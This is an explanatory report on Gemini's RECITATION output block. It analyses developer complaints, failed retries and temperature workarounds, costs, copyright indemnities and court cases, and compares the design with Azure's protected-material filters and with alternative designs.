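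The advice about prompts is most useful when Gemini is writing without a source document. If a developer asks for an explanation of AI and specifies an audience, an example and a length, the answer will probably follow stock introductions less closely. When Gemini is copying from a document, that document is the context, and making it more distinctive would mean changing the text the developer wants back.

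The advice about temperature has become hard to follow. Google deprecated temperature, top_p and top_k starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026. Both models ignore all three settings, and Google tells developers to remove them from requests because future generations will reject requests that contain them. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, custom temperatures have no effect on Vertex AI either.

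Staying on an older model is becoming harder too. According to its release notes, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash since 8 October 2026. A developer who raised the temperature to avoid recitation could lose the benefit without changing any code or seeing an error. Gemini 2.5 models remain available, but since September only to developers who have actively used them before.

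Even where temperature works, developers may have little room to raise it. The guide permits values up to 1.0, which is also the default Google Cloud lists for Gemini 3.6 Flash. If an older model has the same default, a developer who has never changed the setting is already at the guide's limit. The developer in *Gemeni 2.5 models* went up to 1.5, above that limit, with unreliable results.

Google's advice for the newer Interactions API, to modify the input and retry, is even more general. Google's *API errors* gives the same advice for blocks on harmful content, personal data and unsupported languages. It doesn't suggest which part of the input to modify when the cause is recitation.

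### Replies to developers

A few developers have received individual replies. In September 2024, johann-petrak reported that Google's own sample prompt had failed. A GitHub user called gmKeshari replied that the model sometimes generates copyrighted text from its training data, and suggested running the code again or changing the prompt a little. gmKeshari probably worked for Google or on its behalf, because they also labelled and assigned the report, which requires special permissions on GitHub.

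The report closed after johann-petrak tried again and got an answer. That was reasonable for a broken demonstration, but gmKeshari had given only a general explanation, and nobody had found out what the blocked answer resembled.

Halas asked how to identify as a website's owner in order to translate its content. The person who replied wrote that "there is no way to bypass the behavior", which is the clearest public answer on whether developers can turn the check off. They also suggested raising the temperature, changing the safety settings, and adding code to retry the request. The safety settings suggestion is misleading because those settings control the harm filters.

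Martin_Phee got a reply that closely followed the troubleshooting guide and added that the output may resemble text from "copyrighted sources" in the model's training data. The reply did not explain why blocks had suddenly begun after thousands of successful PDFs, or why Gemini had cited a patent application for an FDA document.

It is unclear whether the people who replied to Halas and Martin_Phee work for Google. The second reply closely resembles the guide, as a reply from support staff might, but anyone could have copied the guide. Both replies are therefore weaker evidence of Google's position than its documentation, though nothing in the documentation suggests that the check can be turned off.

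Google's replies to johann-petrak and Martin_Phee both point to the model's training data, while the reply to Halas gives no cause. None of the three replies mentions that a model might match existing text because the user supplied that text and asked for it back. This omission matters because Halas and Martin_Phee were both working from documents of that kind.

### Issue 331677495

Developers also tried Google's Issue Tracker, its public database of bugs and requests. In *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, a participant linked to issue 331677495 and asked others to vote for it. The participant said Google had assigned the issue to someone, but it had been open for two months with no apparent update. Another developer added a vote.

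The thread doesn't record what happened next, and the issue's current state is unclear. Assignment shows only that the issue had reached a person or team, not that Google regarded the behaviour as a fault. Google could have investigated without posting publicly. Still, developers deciding whether to wait for a fix had no information to base that decision on, and the participant who shared the link was considering abandoning Gemini.

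A participant in *No response due to RECITATION finishReason* similarly complained that nobody at Google had responded about how to mitigate the problem.

| Question | Who asked | Answer in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer turn the check off? | *No response due to RECITATION finishReason* | No, according to another participant |
| How can an owner be recognised? | Halas | No way to bypass the check |
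| Can Google exempt certain domains or types of content? | *Encountering the finishReason* | None recorded |
| Why did blocks suddenly become common? | Martin_Phee | A general definition |
| Does a long document in the prompt make blocks more likely? | Daniel | None recorded |
| Why does the same prompt fail every time on the user's own files? | *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search* | None recorded |

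Google's replies are most useful for deciding what to try next. They leave out how long a match has to be, which texts Google compares the output with, and whether it considers text in the prompt, so a developer can't predict which documents will fail without running them.

Developers also have no documented way to contest a block. Google's troubleshooting guide directs customers with unexpected charges from leaked keys to billing support, and those with suspended projects to suspension guidelines. It directs developers with bugs to the developer forum, where several of these questions went unanswered. Google AI Studio has had buttons for rating responses since September 2024, but Google describes them as feedback on quality and doesn't mention blocked answers.

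Google could accept appeals without automatically exempting anyone. A developer could submit a blocked response's identifier, and Google could look up the match and tell the developer whether it came from a stock phrase, a public-domain work or a protected text. Appeals would also give Google examples of false positives, which it could use to improve the check.

### Changes that Google has announced

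Google's release notes for the Gemini API run from 13 December 2023 to 30 October 2026 and contain no entry about the recitation check. Google sometimes announces new filters there, such as the civic integrity safety filter it added on 24 September 2024. The lack of an entry is therefore mild evidence against a major planned change, but Google could easily have updated the list of stored texts or the required length of a match without announcing it.

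Google Cloud states that it doesn't update the configurable content filters for a model version it has already released, but it makes no such commitment for the citation filter. A developer can therefore keep the same prompt and model version, as Martin_Phee apparently did with gemini-1.5-flash-002, and still encounter a different check.

The block rate that Poznanski and colleagues found fell sharply between October 2024 and February 2025. Google may have relaxed the check in that period, but no announcement confirms this. Google has more clearly improved how it reports blocks, since the Interactions API has a dedicated error code for recitation.

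The release notes document another cause of sudden changes. On 21 November 2024, Google switched the model name gemini-1.5-flash to version 002, so developers who used the general name got a different model without editing their software. The rerouting of Gemini 3.5 Flash in October 2026 had the same effect. Logging the model version returned with each response helps to separate the possible causes. If blocks become more common while the version stays the same, the check or the documents have probably changed.

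## Retries and other workarounds

Developers who get a recitation block usually resend the request, raise the temperature, split the input or switch to another model. These workarounds can help when Gemini can paraphrase, but none is reliable when the user needs exact text from a document, because a correct answer still contains the matching passage. They also use tokens and time, and one developer's log from June 2026 has enough detail to calculate how much.

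### A log of 12 blocked calls

On 18 June 2026 an auditing program used gemini-3.5-flash to label accounting data. According to the log in *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests*, the program first successfully labelled 331 accounts in a single request. It then sent 2,692 entries to be labelled, each with an account and a transaction description, in five batches of 500 and one of 192.

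The first batch of 500 came back empty with the finish reason RECITATION. The program retried after 5 seconds and again after another 15, with the same result. It then split the batch into halves of 250. The first half also failed three times, so the program split it into two quarters of 125, and each quarter failed three times as well.

| Entries in the request | Blocked calls | Prompt tokens per call | Prompt tokens in total | Seconds before the block |
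|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 58,851 | 176,553 | 54–65 |
| 250 (first half) | 3 | 35,274 | 105,822 | 31–33 |
| 125 (first quarter) | 3 | 23,527 | 70,581 | 21–33 |
| 125 (second quarter) | 3 | 23,531 | 70,593 | 17–35 |
| Total | 12 | | 423,549 | |

The 12 calls took nearly eight minutes and used about seven times as many prompt tokens as one successful call for the whole batch. Eight of them exactly repeated a request that had just failed. If the program had split the entries after each first failure, it would have reached the same two quarters with four calls and 141,183 prompt tokens.

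Gemini probably had time to write much of its answer before each block, although it may have spent some of that time thinking. The program seems to have run three requests at a time, starting another whenever one finished. If so, the blocked batch took almost a minute on every attempt, while two other batches of 500 took just over 40 seconds each.

### Where the trigger lies

The log contains no errors for the other five batches or for the second 250-entry half, which the program sent at almost the same moment as the first. If all those requests succeeded, everything that triggered the check was in 250 of the 2,692 entries. A fault in the developer's account or a temporary problem at Google would be unlikely to affect only those entries.

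The instructions alone can't have caused the blocks either, because the program sent the same ones with every batch. The two quarters together have 47,058 prompt tokens, while the half that contains the same entries has 35,274. The difference of 11,784 tokens is the length of the instructions, which the program sent twice with the quarters and once with the half. Comparing the two halves with the full batch gives exactly the same length.

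One bad entry can't explain the results, since it would be in only one of the quarters and the other would have passed. Each quarter must have contained at least one trigger, or a run of related entries must have extended across the cut. For example, if the program had sorted the entries by account, the first 250 might have come from a few accounts with very similar descriptions. Gemini's answer could then have been long and repetitive, like the noisy transcriptions that developers have reported. This is only a guess, because the log doesn't include the entries or Gemini's answers.

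More splitting could have settled the question. If each quarter had one entry that triggered the check, and the check gave consistent results, halving each quarter until a single entry remained would take seven more rounds, or 28 calls in all. Those calls would use about 377,000 prompt tokens, fewer than the program had already used. Most of them would be repeated instructions, because the average entry has only 94 tokens.

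Daniel, who built the legal assistant, had asked Google whether splitting documents into chunks reduces blocks. In this log, the offending entries were still blocked in smaller requests, but the entries around them got through. The second half of 250 apparently got through once it was sent separately from the first. Splitting has a drawback for contracts, though, because a clause on page 40 may depend on a definition on page 2.

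A labelling task can also avoid returning the source text if every entry has a number. Gemini can then return only the number and a label, which leaves no descriptions in the answer for the check to match. This would also be a useful test, because if the same 125 entries still failed, copied descriptions could not be the cause.

### How much retries can achieve

The person who replied to Halas suggested retrying the request, but a developer has to program the retry. Google's Python library automatically retries requests up to four times after temporary faults, such as timeouts and exceeded rate limits. A RECITATION response isn't an HTTP error, so it wouldn't trigger these retries. Google also recommends waiting longer before each new attempt, which gives an overloaded server time to recover, but there is no obvious reason why waiting a few seconds would change a text match.

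The best figure for retries comes from the developer scanning public-domain books, who found that 90% of blocked pages failed again. If every retry were independent and equally likely to fail, the share of pages still blocked after *n* retries would be 0.9^*n*. That is 59% after five retries and 35% after ten. It would take 29 retries to get the share below 5%.

The attempts are probably not independent, because the page, the prompt and the model's probabilities stay the same. Only the random choice of tokens changes. According to Google's *Content generation parameters*, the system uses a random seed by default, so this choice can differ on each attempt, but it rarely changes the text when a model is copying a clear page. A developer who has fixed the seed to get repeatable results may not get even this variation.

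In the DAISY Consortium's five runs with an instruction to copy exactly, the transcriptions differed in only a few words. A check that blocked one for a long match would almost certainly have blocked the others.

Some pages are therefore likely to fail nearly every time, while others have a reasonable chance. An average failure rate of 90% on the first retry is compatible with very different results later:

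| What 100 blocked pages might be like | Still blocked after 1 retry | Still blocked after 10 retries |
|---|---|---|
| Every page has a 10% chance of passing each time | 90 | 35 |
| 20 pages have a 50% chance each time, and 80 never pass | 90 | 80 |
| 10 pages always pass on a retry, and 90 never pass | 90 | 90 |

The 35% figure is the best case as long as each page's chance of success stays constant. The easy pages get through first, so the remaining pages are harder on average and the failure rate rises with each round. A developer can check for this by recording the failure rate separately for the first, second and third retries. A steady 90% would support treating retries as independent, while a climb towards 100% would mean further retries are pointless.

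All eight retries in the accounting log failed, but eight are too few to show whether retrying can work. If each retry had an independent 10% chance of passing, all eight would still fail 43% of the time. The failures do rule out a chance near 50%, because eight in a row would then happen only about once in 256 cases.

One or two retries are reasonable for a summary or an explanation, where Gemini may choose different words. For copied text, one retry is enough to tell whether the block is likely to persist. These limits don't apply to trying again weeks later, because Google may have changed the check in the meantime.

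Asking for several answers (candidates) in one request would avoid sending the prompt repeatedly. According to the troubleshooting guide, a request can ask for one to eight candidates, but Google doesn't support this option on Gemini 3 models and tells developers to remove it.

### Raising the temperature

Under the softmax formula, the probability of a token with score *z_i* is proportional to exp(*z_i*/*T*), so a higher temperature *T* brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose Gemini is copying a page and has only two possible next tokens, a correct one with probability 0.999 and a wrong one with probability 0.001. The odds in favour of the correct token are 999 to 1. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves both scores, which reduces the odds to their square root, about 31.6 to 1. The correct token's probability falls to 31.6/32.6, or about 0.969.

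Over 50 tokens, the expected number of errors rises from 0.05 at a temperature of 1 to about 1.5. Over a 400-token page, it rises from 0.4 to about 12. These errors would be hard to spot, because a model's second choice is often another plausible word, name or number. The example is only a rough guide, because real models have many more than two possible tokens at each step and one error can lead to others.

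Raising the temperature defeats the purpose of transcription, because it can break up a match only by introducing errors. It may not even prevent the block. Suppose again that the check requires a match of 50 tokens. It would take at least eight well-spaced errors to break up every such run in a 400-token page. With the random errors in this example, which average 12 per page, only about one page in 70 would have no correct run of 50 tokens.

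Another setting, top-p, can cancel the effect of the higher temperature. *Sampling parameters*, part of the documentation for a program that runs language models, explains that top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen limit. Sample code for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Mintlify, a platform for hosting documentation, sets this limit to 0.95. The correct token, at 0.969, would exceed it alone. If the system applies the temperature first, top-p would then discard the wrong token, and Gemini would copy the page as before.

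That sample code gives a temperature range of 0 to 2, while Google's troubleshooting guide gives 0 to 1 and still recommends a higher temperature for RECITATION. But Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* recommends removing the temperature setting for all Gemini 3 models. A forum user in *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?* pointed out that developers could still change it through the API, so the developer with the accounting data could probably have changed it too.

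That option ended with Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Google Cloud's migration guide tells developers to remove the setting when they move to Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon. The last three came out between 10 and 18 November 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The model guides are newer and more specific than the troubleshooting guide, so developers should follow them where they conflict with it.

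Google suggests replacing the old settings with a system instruction that gives explicit rules. This advice is meant for developers who lowered the temperature to get more consistent answers. It is little help to those who raised the temperature to avoid a block, although they can use the instruction to ask for a paraphrase when the task allows one.

### The LlamaParse outage

Automatic retries can turn a few blocked answers into a wider failure. LlamaIndex's *Engineering Insights* describes how this contributed to disruptions at LlamaParse, the company's commercial service for extracting text from documents. The article also promotes a newer version of the product, but the company admits that its own design was partly at fault, which makes the account more credible.

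LlamaParse passes a document through a chain of AI agents, each of which works on the previous one's output. Recitation filters stopped some agents while they were extracting text, so the next agents received truncated answers or nothing and crashed. This caused an outage in some of the company's document pipelines. Around the same time, a separate problem in which models produced endless spaces or repeated phrases tied up the company's connections.

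LlamaParse then retried blocked requests at different temperatures. According to LlamaIndex, these retries can cascade until model providers return 429 (rate limit exceeded) and 503 (service overloaded) errors across the whole system, which can also affect customers whose documents never triggered a block.

Nested retries multiply the number of calls. An agent may try a request three times before reporting a failure. The program that runs the agent may then restart it, and a third program may restart the whole document. If each layer makes three attempts, one blocked passage leads to 27 calls. The extra calls may exceed a rate limit, and Google's Python library automatically retries the resulting 429 errors.

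LlamaIndex changed its retry rules to account for nesting. Its software now catches the RECITATION finish reason and reports it to the rest of the system instead of crashing. Other developers could get the same protection with a simple, fixed retry limit for each document, shared by all the layers.

The company still retries blocked requests at a different temperature, to encourage the model to paraphrase while keeping the facts. Paraphrasing may be acceptable for a search index, but not for a customer who wants an exact transcription. LlamaIndex had a similar concern with its other problem, and decided against settings that discourage repeated words because a faithful copy of a document may need to repeat them.

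The article doesn't include the number of blocked calls, the models involved or the length of the outage. It is good evidence of how such a failure develops, but not of how common these failures are.

### Who pays for blocked calls

LlamaIndex also states that model providers "often still charge and bill for recitation errors". The statement covers providers in general, not just Google, and LlamaIndex hints at large losses without giving a figure.

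It isn't clear from Google's billing terms whether Google charges for the prompt when it halts a response for recitation. Google doesn't charge for requests that fail with a 400 or 500 error, but its list of these errors for the older interface doesn't include recitation, so developers should assume that they will be charged. Billing is even less clear in the Interactions API, where recitation is an error with no documented HTTP status.

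A forum exchange also suggests that developers pay for blocked requests. In *Are failed or pending requests using OpenAI-compatible Gemini API endpoints billed?*, Ngyn_An asked about the cost of failed requests and was told that a request may count towards usage if the server receives and processes it, even if it fails later. A recitation block fits that description, but the reply didn't mention recitation and isn't an official billing rule.

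The 423,549 prompt tokens in the accounting log would have cost about 64 cents at Gemini 3.5 Flash's input price of $1.50 per million tokens. One successful call for the full batch would have used about 9 cents' worth of prompt tokens. The log recorded no output tokens for the blocked calls. If Google nevertheless charged for the text it withheld, the total could be much higher, because output cost $9.00 per million tokens.

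A runaway program is a greater risk than a single batch. On Google's Prepay plan, developers buy credits and Google deducts usage from them almost immediately. When the credits run out, every API key linked to that billing account stops working, including keys for unrelated projects. Google introduced spending caps for individual projects in March 2026. A developer who relies on automatic retries would be wise to set one.

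Developers can check what they pay for blocked requests by setting up a separate project and using it for a day to send only requests they expect Google to block. Any charge would then come from blocked requests or from the few that succeeded.

### Switching models or tools

Switching to another model may help, because it may word the answer differently or its provider may apply a looser filter. Poznanski and colleagues, for example, chose GPT-4o because of Gemini's recitation errors. But other providers also block text. According to LlamaIndex, OpenAI's equivalent is a finish reason called "content_filter", while Anthropic's Claude usually refuses in words or returns an error. LlamaIndex switches models automatically, but it lists this as a remedy for repeated output, not for recitation.

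Switching between Gemini models is less disruptive but can still change the results. Google Cloud warns that PDFs may use more tokens after a move from Gemini 2.5. From Gemini 3 Pro onwards, Google also doesn't use OCR by default on scanned PDFs. A developer who switches to avoid blocks therefore needs to check the transcriptions' accuracy and cost as well as the number of blocks.

It is also hard to test whether a newer model would have accepted the accounting data, because the redirect to Gemini 3.6 Flash prevents the developer from repeating the original test on the Developer API. In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud still listed Gemini 3.5 Flash for a discounted service that processes requests within about a day. The developer could use that service to send the same 125 entries to both models.

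For exact copying, a program without a language model may be the better choice. The DAISY Consortium ran its 317-page report through ABBYY FineReader 14, a traditional OCR program. FineReader made seven errors in about 68,000 words, all involving accented or non-English characters. Only one error remained after the testers turned on French language support. FineReader has no recitation check to trigger because it recognises letters on the page and doesn't generate text.

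If a PDF already contains digital text, a program such as MuPDF can extract it directly. It also copies any faults in that text, which in this report included "COvID" for "COVID" and words with no spaces between them. Other AI tools made less obvious mistakes. Mistral OCR changed the place name "Portapique" to "Portuguese" in all five runs.

The book developer could keep using Gemini for the 49 pages in 50 that pass and send only the blocked pages to a traditional OCR program. Centuries-old books would be harder for the program to read than a modern printed report because of their worn type and unfamiliar letterforms. Someone would probably have to proofread the OCR output, but a 300-page book would have only about six blocked pages.

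## Why Google blocks matching text, and other designs

Google has legal and financial reasons to stop Gemini from reproducing other people's writing. It has promised many business customers that it will cover copyright claims over Gemini's output, and European courts are deciding when an AI provider is responsible for copied text. But a text match doesn't establish infringement, and Microsoft lets customers turn off a similar filter if they accept more of the legal risk.

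### Google's promise to cover copyright claims

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a legal claim. In 2023 Google Cloud announced two for its AI customers, one for claims about the data Google used for training and one for claims about generated output. If a company used a paragraph written by Gemini in its brochure and a publisher sued over it, the output indemnity could apply.

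Google Cloud's service terms of 22 December 2025 limit this promise to unmodified output and list five exceptions. Google doesn't cover customers who knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or who used it after the rights holder had complained. It also excludes trademark claims over output used in trade, and claims over output that a customer customised with data they had no right to use. Customers also lose cover if they disregard, disable, modify or circumvent the filters, source citations and other tools that Google provides for responsible use.

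The exception for filters still applies if Google changes the filter at the customer's instruction. Its wording is broad enough to include the recitation check, though it doesn't mention recitation. So Google could turn off the check for a customer without having to cover copyright claims over the resulting output.

It's less clear whether a workaround counts as circumvention. Google recommends distinctive prompts and a higher temperature, so a developer who follows that advice has a good defence. The defence is weaker for someone who reformats an answer only to hide a match from the check.

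Many developers who encounter RECITATION don't have this indemnity. In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) listed the Agent Platform API, formerly the Vertex AI API, as a covered service when used with generally available versions of Gemini. The Gemini Developer API isn't on the list. Free services don't qualify, and the December terms exclude preview models from the indemnity. Daniel's legal assistant and the project to scan public-domain books both used gemini-3-flash-preview, so neither had indemnity for its output, but Google still blocked responses in both.

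The exception for customers' data also weakens the case for blocking text that a user supplied. If "customise" includes putting text in a prompt, as seems likely, Google already owes nothing to a customer who pastes in a pirated article and gets it back. Google has revised its terms several times since December, according to Google Cloud's summary of changes, so the current wording may differ.

### Court cases on reproduced text

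Rights holders can also sue an AI provider directly, whatever it has promised its customers. In GEMA v OpenAI, a German collecting society for music rights sued over lyrics by nine well-known authors. It argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and reproduced large parts verbatim in response to simple queries. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the Munich court largely upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages on 11 November 2025, but dismissed a claim that attributing altered lyrics to the authors had violated their personality rights.

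The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the court held the operator, not the users, primarily responsible. A provider therefore can't easily defend itself by saying that a user asked for the text. But in GEMA's case, the model produced lyrics in response to simple questions. A court might treat it differently if a user pastes in a lyric and asks for spelling corrections, because that user already has the words.

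Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests that providers may need filters to comply with the judgment. But filtering the output doesn't remove memorised lyrics from the model, and the court also considered those to be a reproduction, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

The European Audiovisual Observatory points out that the judgment covers only the nine lyrics. It also isn't final, because OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case summary lists the appeal as pending. A British court, however, held that AI models are not infringing copies.

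In Like Company v Google, Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, alleged that Google had trained Gemini on its articles and repeatedly copied them in Gemini's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. A Hungarian court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in April 2025. The CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the dispute as being over chatbot responses partly identical to a publisher's web page.

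Digital Policy Alert's timeline lists a hearing in March 2026 and an opinion from Advocate General Maciej Szpunar on 3 November. An advocate general advises the judges before they rule. The judges usually follow the advice but don't have to. Their judgment is due in the coming months.

*AI And Copyright* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hannes Snellman, explains the test that Szpunar proposed. A chatbot's answer reproduces an article if the chatbot copied the article to create the answer and the article's form of expression is still so recognisable that a reader no longer needs the original. Individual words and very short extracts aren't enough, and anyone may report the facts.

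Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or it has failed to take adequate precautions. The Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* adds that these precautions must be credible and effective. Szpunar thought Google's safeguards seemed appropriate and the example in the case didn't appear to infringe, but the Hungarian court will decide the facts.

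If the judges agree, Google will have a good reason to keep an output check, because its precautions could determine whether it is liable. A narrower check than the current one might be enough, because Szpunar was more concerned with how a provider designs its service than with occasional accidents.

His test also differs from a text match. A literal filter would miss infringing paraphrases that share no long run of words with the original, and it would block some harmless answers, such as the numbers from one to a hundred, which match many web pages. In *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026), the European Publishers Council welcomed Szpunar's view that rewording an article doesn't necessarily remove the need for permission. A developer who gets past the recitation check by asking for a paraphrase could still have a copyright problem.

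Google has also faced a class action from authors and publishers since July 2026. According to Android Authority's *Gemini Notebook now imports your Google Play Books titles* (2026), they allege that Google trained AI models on books from its Play Books store without permission. Google had not formally responded by late August. The reported allegation concerns training, so checking Gemini's output wouldn't resolve it, although any passages that Gemini reproduced might serve as evidence.

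### Stated and inferred motives

Google's public explanation is that it wants Gemini to produce original content. After Szpunar's opinion, a Google spokesperson said Gemini learns linguistic patterns "to create original outputs rather than replicating content" (Landauro and Foo, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, 2026). Google's service terms present filters and citations as tools for using output responsibly. None of these statements gives the cost of lawsuits as the reason for the recitation check.

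That explanation comes from outside Google. A forum member in *Is there a workaround for the 'Recitation' response?* wrote that the check exists "just to avoid litigious action", but offered no evidence. The inference is still reasonable, because researchers have found that production models can still reproduce long passages from published books, and Google could have to pay its customers' damages as well as its own.

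Developers were reporting RECITATION in early 2024, before the Hungarian referral and the Munich judgment, so those court cases can't have prompted the original check. The indemnity doesn't fully explain the check either, because Google also blocks output that the indemnity doesn't cover. Running one check for everyone may be easier than varying it with each customer's contract.

### The case against blocking every match

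A match doesn't show whether copying the text infringes copyright. The user may own the text or have a licence, the copyright may have expired, or the law may allow the quotation, as it often does in a review.

Google could reply that it can't verify ownership for every API request. No complete register records who owns what, and a licence may cover only certain countries or uses. A lawyer might need days to work out the rights to one document, while an API has to respond in seconds.

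This is a good argument against investigating every request, but not against letting customers accept the risk themselves. Google could also check some relevant facts without an investigation, such as whether the matching words were already in the prompt.

Google's incentives may explain why it blocks so readily. Suppose that a wrong block costs Google *c* and that letting an infringing copy through costs it *L* on average. If *p* is the probability that a match infringes, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, and letting the answer through has an expected cost of *pL*. Blocking is cheaper for Google when:

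*p* > *c*/(*c* + *L*)

If *c* is $1 and *L* is $1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. Google would then save money by blocking a type of match even if 99.8% of such matches were harmless. These figures are illustrative, but a large gap between *c* and *L* is plausible because a wrong block mostly harms the developer, through problems such as missing pages and failed retries. If the customer took on most of the legal risk and *L* fell to $1, the threshold would rise to 50%.

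### Azure and GitHub Copilot

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Azure's closest equivalent to the recitation check is protected-material detection, which Shao (2024) announced as generally available in September 2024. It compares a model's answers with an index of songs, news articles, recipes and selected web content. A selective index should produce fewer harmless matches than a search of the whole web, but Microsoft's announcement gives no error rate to test this.

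Azure has separate detectors for text and code. According to an early 2025 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, both are on by default, but any customer can turn them off. Customers can also choose between filter mode, which blocks a match, and annotate mode, which labels it and lets the answer through. For code, the label can include a public GitHub repository that contains the same code, along with the repository's licence. For text, the label shows only whether Azure detected and filtered a match, so a writer can't use it to find the source.

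Customers who turn the detectors off can lose their legal protection. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against copyright claims over the models' output and pay any adverse judgments, if they use the required safeguards. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires the text detector to block matches in journalism, writing assistance and other open text generation. For code, labelling matches is enough if the customer complies with the cited licence.

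Customers must also instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test their product for copied content and keep a report of the results. Azure has an asynchronous option, in which the filter can flag text after the customer has received it. Microsoft doesn't cover text flagged this way.

Microsoft sets no additional requirements for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, so a developer could transcribe a public speech without the text detector and remain eligible for cover. The same job on Gemini could end in a RECITATION block. Proofreading probably counts as writing assistance under Microsoft's rules, but it's less clear how Microsoft would classify a language model that transcribes scanned pages.

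GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, offers a similar setting in Copilot for suggestions that match public code. Since November 2023, Microsoft has required customers who want protection against copyright claims either to block these suggestions or to label them and comply with the cited licences.

| Service | Choices for matching output | Main conditions for copyright cover |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Vertex AI | No documented setting | Paid service, generally available model, no circumvention of filters |
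| Gemini Developer API | No documented setting | Not on Google Cloud's list of covered services |
| Azure OpenAI, open text generation | Block, label or turn detector off | Block |
| Azure OpenAI, code generation | Block, label or turn detector off | Block, or label and comply with licences |
| GitHub Copilot | Block or label | Block, or label and comply with licences |

A proofreader who turns off Microsoft's text detector will probably lose the company's legal cover, so Microsoft isn't clearly more generous with that cover. But the customer can decide whether to keep it. A library that transcribes 300-year-old books has little need of protection against copyright claims and could sensibly give it up to get every page.

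### Four alternative designs

Google could make the recitation check less disruptive in several ways. The table compares four designs for people who proofread, translate or transcribe text they are entitled to use.

| Design | Proofreader | Translator | Transcriber | Main way to abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt text in the prompt | Helps | Rarely helps | Helps if the file contains digital text | Reformatting pirated text |
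| Label matches instead of blocking | Helps | Helps | Helps | Extracting protected text from the model |
| Accept a signed statement of rights | Helps | Helps if the statement covers the translation | Helps | Making false statements |
| Approve source domains | Helps with text on an approved site | Helps if the matching translation is on an approved site | Helps with text on an approved site | Posting other people's work on an approved site |

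### Exempting text in the prompt

Google could ignore a match if the same passage appears in the user's prompt. This would need little computing power. Daniel's 255,707-token contract prompt contains 255,698 overlapping runs of ten tokens, and a Bloom filter with ten bits per run would take only about 320 kilobytes. The check could look up each matching run in the filter before deciding whether to block the answer.

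A proofreader would benefit most, because nearly all the output is already in the prompt. Some matches could remain if a correction restored the published wording of an article. But an isolated one-token correction would appear in only ten runs, which together would span 19 tokens. A check that required 50 matching tokens would not block them.

The exemption would rarely help with translation, because the output shares few words with the prompt, so the developer with the Hebrew passage would still have been blocked. For transcription, Google could compare the output with a PDF's digital text, but a scanned page or recording has no such text. Google could run traditional OCR or speech recognition on these first and allow for small differences, but this would cost more and might fail on poor scans or noisy audio.

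Someone could paste in a pirated article and ask for a clean copy, but they would already have the text. If they pasted in the first page of a novel and asked for the second, the check would still apply because that page wasn't in the prompt.

The exemption should include files users upload to File Search but exclude web pages Google retrieves. A user may never have had access to those pages, and Szpunar's opinion concerns the reuse of articles a chatbot has retrieved. The law on text from users is also somewhat uncertain, because the Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether a provider reproduces an article when a user's prompt matches or refers to it and the chatbot then displays its content. A broad "yes" would make this exemption riskier for Google.

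### Labelling matches

Google's published data format already includes an action called CITE, so its software may need little change to label more matches instead of blocking them. Proofreaders, translators and transcribers would get their text, along with a warning and perhaps a source, and the developer could decide what to do about the match. Microsoft gives the example of a recipe website that checks generated recipes and revises or blocks any that match a protected one.

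This design would be the easiest to abuse, because someone who wanted a free copy of a novel could ignore the label and keep the text. A label also doesn't undo a reproduction, so it would give Google little protection under the Munich court's reasoning, and Szpunar might not consider it an effective precaution.

Labelling works better for code because many public repositories have licences that allow reuse on certain conditions. A developer who sees the licence can comply with it. A newspaper article usually has no such licence, so the user may only learn from a label that they need permission.

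### A signed statement of rights

A customer could sign a statement that they have the right to reproduce certain material and accept responsibility for any claims. Google could then turn off the check for that customer's project and withdraw the output indemnity. The signed statement would be stronger than a claim of ownership in a prompt, because Google would know who had signed it and could act if it was false.

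Google Cloud's terms already make customers responsible for obtaining the rights they need to use their data. A signed statement would make this duty more specific. Microsoft lets customers apply to modify its guardrails, so individual review is practical for at least some requests.

The statement would help proofreaders and transcribers who know what they are copying. It would be harder for translators to use, because Gemini might reproduce someone else's translation from its training data without the translator knowing that translation exists. Translators would have to vouch for the output as well as the source, and they couldn't honestly do that without checking.

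A dishonest customer could sign and then copy protected books. Google could limit the damage by identifying customers, restricting the exemption to one project and withdrawing it after a valid complaint. But the rights holder hasn't signed anything and could still sue Google. The customer's promise to pay would be worth little if they had no money, so Google might offer this option only to large companies, which would exclude a person scanning old books on their own.

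Products with many users would create another difficulty. Daniel could sign for the legal assistant, but its users choose which documents to upload. He would need a similar promise from them, and he would be no better able than Google to verify it.

### Approved source domains

The rights holder in *Encountering the finishReason* asked Google to approve specific domains. Google could let customers list websites they own or have permission to use, and ignore matches from those sites. It already verifies control of websites for Search Console, its service for site owners. Google Cloud's terms for Vertex AI Search also require customers to use only domains they own or are authorised to use, although agreeing to those terms doesn't prove ownership or authorisation.

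This would help someone proofread their own web pages or transcribe a scanned document they had also published online. It would help with a translation only if the matching version was on an approved site. Approving all of Sefaria wouldn't settle the Hebrew case, because its translations have different licences.

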